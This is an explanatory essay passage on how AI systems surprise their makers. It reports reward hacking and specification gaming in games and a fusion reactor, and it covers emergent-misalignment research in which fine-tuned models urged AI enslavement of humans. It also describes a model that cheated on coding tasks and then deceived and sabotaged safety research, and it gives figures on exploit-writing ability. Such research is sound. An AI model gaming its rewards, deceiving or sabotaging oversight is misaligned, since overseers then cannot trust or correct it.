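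That collection is now mainly of historical interest because it does not cover the systems that matter most today. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues, who include two of its organisers, published a sequel that extends to reinforcement learning and large language models. They sought cases by advertising on social media and writing to researchers whose stories they had heard. The sequel has 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and the other ten come from papers, interviews and blog posts. Dharna and colleagues give the source of every case, and they contacted some of the original researchers to clarify details. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone, because they wanted behaviour that appeared while people were researching something else.

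### Three games

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players try to finish ahead of the other boats and also earn points for hitting targets along the way. In 2016, researchers at the AI company OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play it. They followed the usual practice of using the game's score as the reward, and assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course. Without needing to finish the race, the agent scored on average about 20% higher than human players.

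Dharna and colleagues record no fix. They point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or the course had lacked a lagoon, so nobody could have found the flaw by reading the reward rule alone. This looks like an uncomputed consequence, because the researchers assumed without checking that a high score meant a finished race, the same sort of mistake Turing made about voltages.

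A stranger case comes from NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Martin Klissarov and colleagues wanted an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Getting there takes fighting, planning and long survival, and earlier methods had often failed. The researchers trained the agent with an extra reward based on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, a rate nobody had achieved before.

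The researchers found that the agent never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the agent's character hallucinate. In NetHack, hallucination makes every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance at random. Eventually a monster beside the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. Whoever wrote the check had assumed that anything displayed as the Oracle was the Oracle.

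The score was surprising as an improbable outcome, since the researchers had been hoping for success. The route to it was almost certainly an unconceived possibility. Anyone who knew both the game and the checking program could have worked it out, but there is no sign that anybody had considered it. The flaw was already there when earlier agents trained in the same environment, but they had not found it. Klissarov's team suspected that their own agent did because it explored more deeply. The failure of weaker agents to find the flaw was therefore poor evidence that the task was sound. Dharna and colleagues again report no fix.

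OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker were surprised repeatedly when they trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders had a head start. In the first version the ground was endless, so the hiders picked up a wall, ran away backwards behind it, and always won. The researchers then enclosed the space and penalised agents for leaving it.

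For a while the agents did what the researchers had hoped. The hiders barricaded themselves into rooms, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. Later, seekers began to climb onto a box and "surf" it across the floor to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the game.

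The endless retreat was close to an uncomputed consequence, since the researchers knew that the ground had no edge and that the hiders moved first. Box surfing also followed from a rule of the simulation, but probably no one had thought of riding on boxes, so it fits better as an unconceived possibility. The vanishing ramps do too. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case agents got through the new walls. If so, the case resembles the evolved radio, because the researchers had thought about agents leaving the play area but not about ramps leaving it.

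### A fusion reactor

A tokamak is a machine that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas, or plasma, so that atoms can fuse. Keeping the plasma stable is difficult, and physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center had spent years perfecting their controllers. A team of AI researchers tested whether a neural network trained by reinforcement learning could do the job. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds. Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, later recalled that the physicists were in awe because they had thought it impossible.

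They were less pleased when they saw how the network had done it. It was using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were afraid something would break and asked the team not to use that controller again. The researchers removed those coils from the network's available actions and retrained it, and the new controller worked without the strain.

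In this case, the grade of surprise depends on whose expectations are considered. The physicists had thought the success itself improbable, or had even ruled it out. They also knew that using those coils was a bad idea and could have described the danger if asked. Riedmiller explained that the network lacked this knowledge, and the people who set up its training had evidently not written it in. They had probably never conceived of the strain. A conversation beforehand might have prevented it, but a physicist would have had to mention something that no human engineer would do.

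### Welcome surprises

In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played an odd move that is now known as Move 37. It was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Players learn from an early age to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. AlphaGo won the game.

Marc Lanctot, who had helped to build AlphaGo, told Dharna and colleagues about watching the game from DeepMind's London office. His colleague Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo, was explaining the moves to the room and was taken aback. The group spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the program's plan might be.

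Nothing needed fixing, because the designers wanted the program to win. Move 37 was an improbable outcome, since any complete list of legal moves would have included it. Its strength was an uncomputed consequence, because it followed from the rules of Go but nobody had done the calculation. The move exposed an assumption in the players' rule of thumb about lines, and players have benefited from abandoning it. A 2023 study that Lanctot mentions found that people's play had improved through moves they learned from such programs.

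In a less famous case, the designer's expectation is better documented because it was a number. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled simulated optical experiments at random to search for complex forms of entanglement, a link between the states of separate particles. He let the program use two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons in any of three linked states, so he believed the absolute limit was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later the program had found an experiment that produced 10 dimensions.

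Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, with both possibilities in a quantum superposition, and this supplied the extra dimension. Another physicist had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn did not know of it. He had not thought of this arrangement, although he had considered a result above 9 and ruled it out.

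### Emergent misalignment

In all these cases a system pursued its objective by an unexpected route. In February 2025, researchers announced a different kind of surprise, in which a model's behaviour changed far beyond anything its training had rewarded. The change followed *fine-tuning*, in which developers take a model that has already learned from vast amounts of text and train it further on a small set of examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) defines *emergent misalignment* as broad misbehaviour, far outside the area of the fine-tuning, that results from fine-tuning a model on a narrow undesirable behaviour.

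Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an accidental discovery by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI, who were studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code. Each request was followed by an answer with a security hole that the answer did not mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as they expected. When they asked it to rate its own alignment with human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100.

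The researchers then tested whether the low rating matched the model's behaviour. The model refused to give a recipe for napalm. But when they asked it harmless questions, such as what to do about boredom or what it thought about AI and humans, it sometimes recommended taking expired medicine or said that AI should enslave humanity. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

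Control experiments showed that the security holes mattered but were not enough by themselves to cause the misalignment. It disappeared when the researchers trained a model on similar code without the flaws. It mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for example for a class on computer security. Evans suggests that the implied deception of a naive user causes the misalignment, and that weaker models may not grasp this deception. Weaker models did show much less misalignment with this data. Other data affected them more. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and got malicious answers about 40% of the time.

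Unusually, people in this case were also asked to predict the result before they learned it. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, recorded with the podcast's host, Qureshi, in the summer of 2026, Evans recalls a "little survey" that asked people to predict the outcome without revealing that there was a surprising result. They did not expect it, and Evans knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted it. The survey was informal and Evans gave no figures, but it is better evidence than a researcher's memory of being astonished. For the team, the effect was an unconceived possibility when they began the fine-tuning. For anyone who considered it in the survey and thought it unlikely, it would have been an improbable outcome instead, because the question had raised the possibility.

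The original experiment was artificial, since few developers would train a model on thousands of hidden security holes. Anthropic later tried a setup closer to its normal practice, reinforcement learning on coding tasks, some of which the model could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it also became deceptive, and it tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers had it work on a real codebase. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* notes that in one experiment the researchers gave the model hints about manipulating the rewards, so the model did not discover all of the cheating on its own.

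Evans also describes an unstaged case involving Anthropic's "helpful-only" models, which answer even dangerous requests. Anthropic keeps these models so that its staff can measure what a model could do without safeguards. In 2026, it emerged that some of them had malicious tendencies of their own, which the company had neither intended nor noticed. Evans points out that Anthropic would not release such models, but that its staff use them while developing the next generation.

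Researchers still disagree about why training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour more widely. One explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens a bad one. Evans finds it plausible that a generally malicious assistant is easier to learn than one that is malicious about Python code and kind about everything else, because hardly any text describes the second kind. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two rival explanations, one based on the intentions that the training data imply and the other on the training process itself, and leaves the question open.

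Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the explanation based on character and argue that the effect is predictable. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they recorded the models' internal activity on each of 822 test prompts and measured how far it was from the average for the prompts in the fine-tuning data. After the fine-tuning, the prompts that had been closest to that average tended to draw the most malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship. The same content produced about half as much misalignment when written as code as when written as advice.

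The correlation of −0.73 probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-correlated layer of each model, though many other layers gave similar results. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used models' internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how they would score afterwards.

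The effect may also be less robust than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to apparently minor features of the data. For instance, a few good examples had seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers found that this was largely due to differences in answer length.

The 2025 discovery is still surprising in retrospect. The information that Li and colleagues used was already inside the models, but nobody knew that it mattered. Their method shows where misalignment will appear, but someone must first think to look for it. The grade is different for later developers, because a team that knows this work and still fails to check its fine-tuning data would be facing an uncomputed consequence.

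### How much the anecdotes can prove

Studies of emergent misalignment include controls, rates and replications. The other cases are mostly single stories, and they can show less because people collected surprises and left out programs that did what everyone expected. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and assumed in their call that AI constantly surprises researchers. Lehman and colleagues described their selection as a "greatest hits" collection.

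Nobody has counted the projects from which these collections of surprises were drawn, so the collections can't show how often surprises happen. Twenty-six surprises would be far more alarming in a hundred projects than in a million. Accounts of individual projects also tend to leave out the uneventful runs. When Dharna and colleagues retell the evolved radio, for example, they do not mention that half of the runs produced accurate oscillators. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their cases that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, but their collection can't establish it, and they suggest surveying researchers to measure how often it happens.

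The two collections could also understate how often surprises happen. Academic papers usually present the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, and many surprises are just a nuisance to the researchers who encounter them. For every story in the collections, there may be many that researchers fixed and forgot. The true rate could be much higher or much lower than the collections make it seem.

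Another weakness of these accounts is that they rely partly on memory. Silver described Move 37 in an interview four years after the match, and Riedmiller spoke about the tokamak a year after the team published its results. The evidence for what the systems did is fairly secure, because games leave records and several people saw the results. It is much less secure for what the designers had expected, since hindsight can distort their memories and few of them wrote their expectations down. The grades of surprise depend on those expectations, so most of the grades given here are tentative.

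The collections are stronger evidence that certain behaviours are possible. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a program cannot surprise the people who wrote it. The collections also show that similar exploits turn up independently. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over the ground. The creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, which was fast enough to score well. Years later, reinforcement learning produced closely related tricks in a different simulator. When separate teams using different methods get similar results, one careless programmer is unlikely to be the cause.

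### Is reward hacking still surprising?

Dharna and colleagues observe that most experienced developers now expect most reward functions to have loopholes. If a developer thinks it 90% likely that an agent will find one, the discovery carries only about 0.15 bits of Shannon surprise, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Still calling such events surprising can seem odd, and a team that leaves an agent unwatched today has less excuse than OpenAI had in 2016.

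But knowing that something will go wrong does not tell anyone what to fix. The tokamak team could remove the troublesome coils only after identifying them. A developer who is sure that something will go wrong can still watch what an agent does instead of trusting its score, which is how researchers discovered the hallucinating NetHack agent, but this catches a loophole only after the agent has found it.

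The more closely a new case resembles old ones, the less surprising it is. In 2019 Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, and rewarded them for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields grow back. The agents learned to spare those units, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. As in the CoastRunners lagoon, the designers had rewarded something that renews itself. Someone who had learned that lesson from the boat could have predicted the problem with the shields, which makes it an uncomputed consequence.

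In the same project, agents also learned to run outside the area where the researchers' software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in player then took over their units and played well enough to raise the agents' rewards, so the researchers at first thought the training was going well. They eventually changed how the boundary worked, but a lesson about renewable targets would not have led them to check it beforehand.

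## When a system can do more than its makers forecast

Designers rarely write down what they expect a system to do, so much of the evidence about surprise comes from their memories. Developers of large language models are a partial exception. Training a model costs so much that they want to know beforehand how well it will perform, and they can forecast its average error in predicting text very well.

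### A smooth average

That quantity is the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average Shannon surprise of the actual next token over a large body of text. A loss of 3 bits means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 8.

As developers add computing power, and enlarge the model and its training data to match, the loss falls along a curve that researchers call a *scaling law*:

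$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the loss and *C* the computing power, while *C*<sub>0</sub> and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller training runs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put α at roughly 0.05. At that value, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, so a loss of 3 bits falls to about 2.67. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the computing power. Similar laws hold for the size of the model and the amount of data, though too little of any one of the three limits the gains from the others. The loss cannot keep falling forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable however good the predictor.

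The average performance of large language models improves with scale along a curve regular enough for developers to budget with. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, observed that this regularity had made building such models less like trial and error and more like engineering. But it also warned that particular abilities could depart sharply from the average. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable values) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

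Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's performance on one task to forecasting a single day's weather, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average. Any one task is also a tiny part of what a model learns to predict. Suppose that answers to sums make up one token in 100,000, and that the probability a model gives the right answers rises from 1 in 1,000 to almost 1. Its loss on those tokens falls by about 10 bits, but its average loss falls by only 0.0001 bits. A developer watching the average loss curve would not notice that the model had learned to add.

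### Are the jumps real?

Wei and colleagues (2022) called such abilities *emergent*. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their definition, models perform an emergent task no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Such an ability is very hard to forecast from small models because their scores on the task are flat. Emergent misalignment is a separate matter, since it concerns fine-tuning.

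Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps might be a mirage that the scoring produces. Tests commonly give a point for a perfect answer and nothing for one that is nearly right. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a mistake in any of them ruins the result, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>:

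| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right out of ten | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

A researcher who counts completed tasks sees almost no progress until accuracy per step passes 70%, and then a steep climb, even though counting correct steps would show steady improvement throughout.

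GPT-3's addition fits this explanation fairly well. If an answer has three digits and all of them must be right, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit, a much gentler rise. Gopher's exam fits less well, because each question takes only one choice. The model's probability for the right option can rise gradually until it exceeds the probability for each wrong one, and the mark then switches from 0 to 1. But the total score jumps only if this happens on many questions at around the same scale.

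Even where the scoring explains a jump, the change in what people can do with the model is real, because a hacker who gets nine steps of a ten-step attack right has not broken in. Schaeffer's argument gives developers something better to measure beforehand, but they still need to forecast accuracy per step, and a small error in that forecast becomes a large one over the whole task. A developer who expects 90% accuracy per step and gets 95% is off by 5 points on each step but by about 25 points on a ten-step task.

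Later work has not produced a dependable method for forecasting capabilities. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy on tasks often follows a simple power law in computing power under controlled conditions, but noisy scores, emergent abilities and differences in how developers train their models frequently break the pattern in realistic settings. Developers also do a lot of training after the main run, which can change a model's scores substantially without changing the computing power in the formula. Some researchers now predict the loss from computing power and then the score from the loss, while others pick out the subset of tasks that behave predictably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says that a good choice of measure can ease the problem, but that reliable prediction "remains a challenge". Anthropic's August 2026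 *Risk Report* still lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about the cause of many jumps, but as Wei and colleagues argued, a developer who looks only at small models' scores may still fail to predict them.

### What developers forecast about their own models

Makers of AI systems have sometimes expected far too much of them. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They had no scaling law to extrapolate from, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997.

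The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts that OpenAI made before it finished training the model. OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code, using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It also forecast how often the model would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval, using runs with at most a thousandth of that computing power. For this it averaged the logarithm of the success rate on each problem, which changes more smoothly than a count of solved problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were mostly good, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

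The report also describes a trend that reversed. In a task named Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did very well, which no one extrapolating from those models would have expected.

Anthropic has more recently published a trend line for general ability, using an index that combines hundreds of tests into one score. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, the company reported that the line had bent upward. Progress after the bend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model the researchers took as the turning point. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's figures as a trend of 13.6 points a year, with Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. That gap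 equals about five months of progress at the trend's rate. The error bars were large because few of the tests were hard enough to measure the new model precisely.

A trend line is weaker evidence of what designers expected than OpenAI's forecasts are. Anthropic introduced the measure with this model, so the line shows what someone could have extrapolated, not what anyone at the company expected. The researchers partly guarded against hindsight by recalculating the index for each past release using only the data available on that date.

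Anthropic attributes the bend to specific advances by human researchers but keeps the details confidential. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi doubts that the model broke the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but he considers the renewed ability to build larger models to be effectively a break in itself. In June, Anthropic reported that the model's successor, Mythos 5, was back on the expected trend line for ability at AI research.

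Anthropic staff also overestimated Mythos Preview at first. Several times in the early weeks of internal use, they credited it with making a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up on these claims, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

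### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

Mythos Preview drew most attention for its ability to attack software, which led Anthropic to restrict its release. Attacking software takes two abilities. *Vulnerability discovery* is finding a weakness, such as a line of code that lets an outsider overwrite part of a computer's memory. *Exploit development* is turning a known weakness into a working attack.

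"We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Anthropic wrote in a passage that Claw Times quotes, adding that they had emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) similarly attributes them to the model's strong coding and reasoning skills. The explanation is plausible, because a security flaw is a kind of bug and programmers spend much of their time looking for bugs. It also makes the ability less mysterious than "emerged" might suggest, since somebody who knew that Anthropic was trying hard to make its models better at code could have expected them to get better at finding and exploiting security flaws.

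The size of the improvement was harder to anticipate. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn weaknesses it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The researchers reported that Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times when they repeated the experiment (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

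The ratio of 181 to 2 is better evidence of the model's reliability than of the variety of attacks it could build. In a formal version of the test, Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which the model picked out repeatedly from different starting points. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which normally contains an attack. When the researchers removed the two bugs, Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models. Across the versions with and without those bugs, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one.

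Harder tests appeared within weeks. One, described in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), used 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview was able to run any code it chose on 21 of them. Only one other model did this, on two flaws and with the help of proprietary software. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the test, had already discussed one of Mythos Preview's methods with another exploit writer, and they had dismissed it as too complex. The episode resembles Move 37 because experts already knew of the option and had wrongly ruled it out.

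The fullest outside assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and fitted a straight line to models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, reaching a score the trend predicted for roughly November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had denied that the two models differed much. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

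Nearly all of those tests measure exploitation. Epoch AI measured discovery by counting the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws with the new model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited library that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

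*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, April 2026) noted that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and could not tell how often the model wrongly flagged sound code. Collections of anecdotes have the same weakness. Later reports partly addressed this problem. Epoch AI notes that curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both found relatively few false alarms. A model that can build an exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real, so the gain in discovery may come mainly from its reports needing less human checking.

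Anthropic published no dated forecast of how well the model would hack, so there is only indirect evidence of how much the result surprised the company. Its researchers called the result a "step-change", and Cheng and colleagues recall that no public test at the time of release was hard enough to capture it. In simulations, the amount of money models could steal from programs that hold cryptocurrency had been doubling about every 1.1 months, and Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that they expected this trend to level off eventually. Growth has so far sped up instead, with a doubling time of 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5. The forecast has not failed, because it gave no date for the leveling off.

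But the company already knew that its models were improving at this work. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute calls the model a step up in a field where performance "was already rapidly improving". Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises, whereas a year earlier no model could solve any, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Anthropic was probably surprised by how much the model had improved, and much less by the fact that it had improved.

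### What outsiders forecast

Outside forecasters have documented their predictions better than developers have, though their errors show only what informed people without inside knowledge expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the largest study, which began in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and climate or *superforecasters*, people with proven records of accurate prediction. They argued with one another and gave probabilities, with incentives for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the experts and superforecasters did about equally well across them.

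Experts and superforecasters both expected too little of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than anticipated on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (the type of exam that Gopher took) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that models reached, while superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. In Shannon's terms, the MMLU result carried 2 bits of surprise for the experts and 3.8 bits for the superforecasters, who were slightly less surprised than they would be by four heads in a row. Being this far off on several related questions is a substantial error, but the results were hardly astonishing.

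Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the scores at the end of the year. The medians were about right for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and RE-Bench, a test of AI research, and fairly close for two other tests. For the hacking test Cybench, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Explanations from some respondents suggest this was partly because they expected the test to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Months later, Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic gave it, on all ten attempts at each.

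Individual pundits vary more than medians do. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that when asked when AI would match the best human forecasters, Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years and Tyler Cowen said 1 to 2. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, so at least by that measure, Silver's estimate was far too long.

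When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A rise this steep does not by itself show that anyone was surprised, since that depends on what each person had forecast.

### Further along a known scale

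A superforecaster who gave a score a 7% chance had conceived of it, so for that person it was an improbable outcome. Mythos Preview's exploits seem to have been the same grade of surprise for Anthropic. Its staff had already tested earlier models for hacking and had seen one of them break into Firefox's engine twice, but the new model improved on those results by more than the trend suggested. The result may also have been partly an uncomputed consequence. A team that measures accuracy on each step of an attack but never multiplies the figures together can miss a jump that its own data imply.

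A benchmark becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. Once a model solves everything in Cybench, a developer relying on that test can't distinguish it from a much better model. Anthropic could tell that Mythos Preview was exceptional because its researchers also had it attack real software.

Some abilities have never been measured, so there is no score to forecast. Ganguli and colleagues note that developers may not know most of what a trained model can do, since an ability can stay hidden until somebody types an input that reveals it. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for role-playing. Players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss anything, which gave them general access to GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues also tested models like GPT-3 as recommendation systems and were surprised that larger models did better,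 although the models had seen hardly any explicit examples of the task. Researchers could plot and extrapolate these results only after somebody had thought of the test.

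## Why expected-utility theory cannot represent an outcome nobody conceived

Expected-utility theory is limited in a similar way to forecasts of test scores, because it weighs only the outcomes that the decision-maker lists. How much this matters depends on the grade of surprise.

### Savage's framework

The best-known version of the theory comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954, a state is a description of every relevant aspect of the world, an *event* is a set of states, and an act is a function that assigns one outcome, or *consequence*, to each state.

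Savage's example is a man who offers to finish his wife's omelet. She has already broken five good eggs into a bowl. The sixth may be rotten, and he can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With invented probabilities and utilities, his problem looks like this:

| | Sixth egg is good (0.9) | Sixth egg is rotten (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Break into bowl** | six-egg omelet: 10 | no omelet, five good eggs lost: 0 |
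| **Break into saucer** | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 9.5 | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 7.5 |
| **Throw away** | five-egg omelet, good egg wasted: 7 | five-egg omelet: 8 |

The expected utilities are 9.0, 9.3 and 7.1, so he should use the saucer. With *f*(*s*) for the consequence of act *f* in state *s*, act *f* is at least as good as *g* exactly when

$$\sum_{s} P(s)\,U(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(g(s))$$

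Savage derived probabilities and utilities from preferences. He proved that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, the person chooses as if they assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every consequence, and maximised expected utility. One postulate rules out preferring *f* to *g*, *g* to *h*, and *h* to *f*. A person's probabilities come, roughly speaking, from which bets they would rather take, but somebody who has never thought of an event has no preferences about bets on it.

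Savage saw that a person might not know what an act would lead to. A man making a six-egg omelet, for example, might not know whether one rotten egg would spoil it. Savage handled this by adding states of the world. The egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either spoils the rest or doesn't, which makes four states instead of two. He thought this obviously worked in general, and it does work for any question the person has thought to ask.

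### Small worlds

Anyone who must list every relevant state before choosing will soon have an impossibly long list. Savage discussed this under the proverb "Look before you leap", which he contrasted with the one about crossing bridges when you come to them. Taken to its extreme, looking before you leap would mean choosing a single, fully detailed policy for the rest of your life, given everything that might happen. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He thought people should instead apply the theory to *small worlds*, simplified problems in which they can look ahead. He could not say how to select one, and believed it might be a matter of judgement and experience.

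Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, writes that Savage said it would be ridiculous to apply his theory outside a small world. This somewhat overstates what Savage wrote. His remark was about looking ahead without limit, and he still used the idea of one grand decision to work out his theory. But Binmore is right that Savage did not offer the theory as a practical method for every decision.

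Savage made small worlds by merging states. If someone cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, the state "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 (2<sup>11</sup>) states of the whole dozen, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven. The only states he mentioned leaving out altogether were those the person regards as virtually impossible.

The table for Layzell's decision did not capture the evolved radio's value, though a defender of the theory could use this point to argue that the radio was on the list. The radio circuits did not oscillate, so perhaps the column in which oscillation never starts covered them. But that column's payoff of −1 was for a wasted run, and the radio was worth much more than that to two researchers interested in new sense organs.

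Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, illustrate the same difficulty with an investor who can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti, and who considers only whether it will rain. Investing pays 10 if there is no revolution in Haiti and −100 if there is one, whatever the weather. In a table with columns only for rain and no rain, no single payoff for investing is correct in either column. Savage treated the consequences in a small world as uncertain prospects in the larger one, so he could have entered an average payoff. But calculating that average requires a probability of revolution, which the investor has not considered. Savage also admitted that he knew of no practical test for whether the probabilities in a small world agree with those in the larger one.

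### Improbable outcomes

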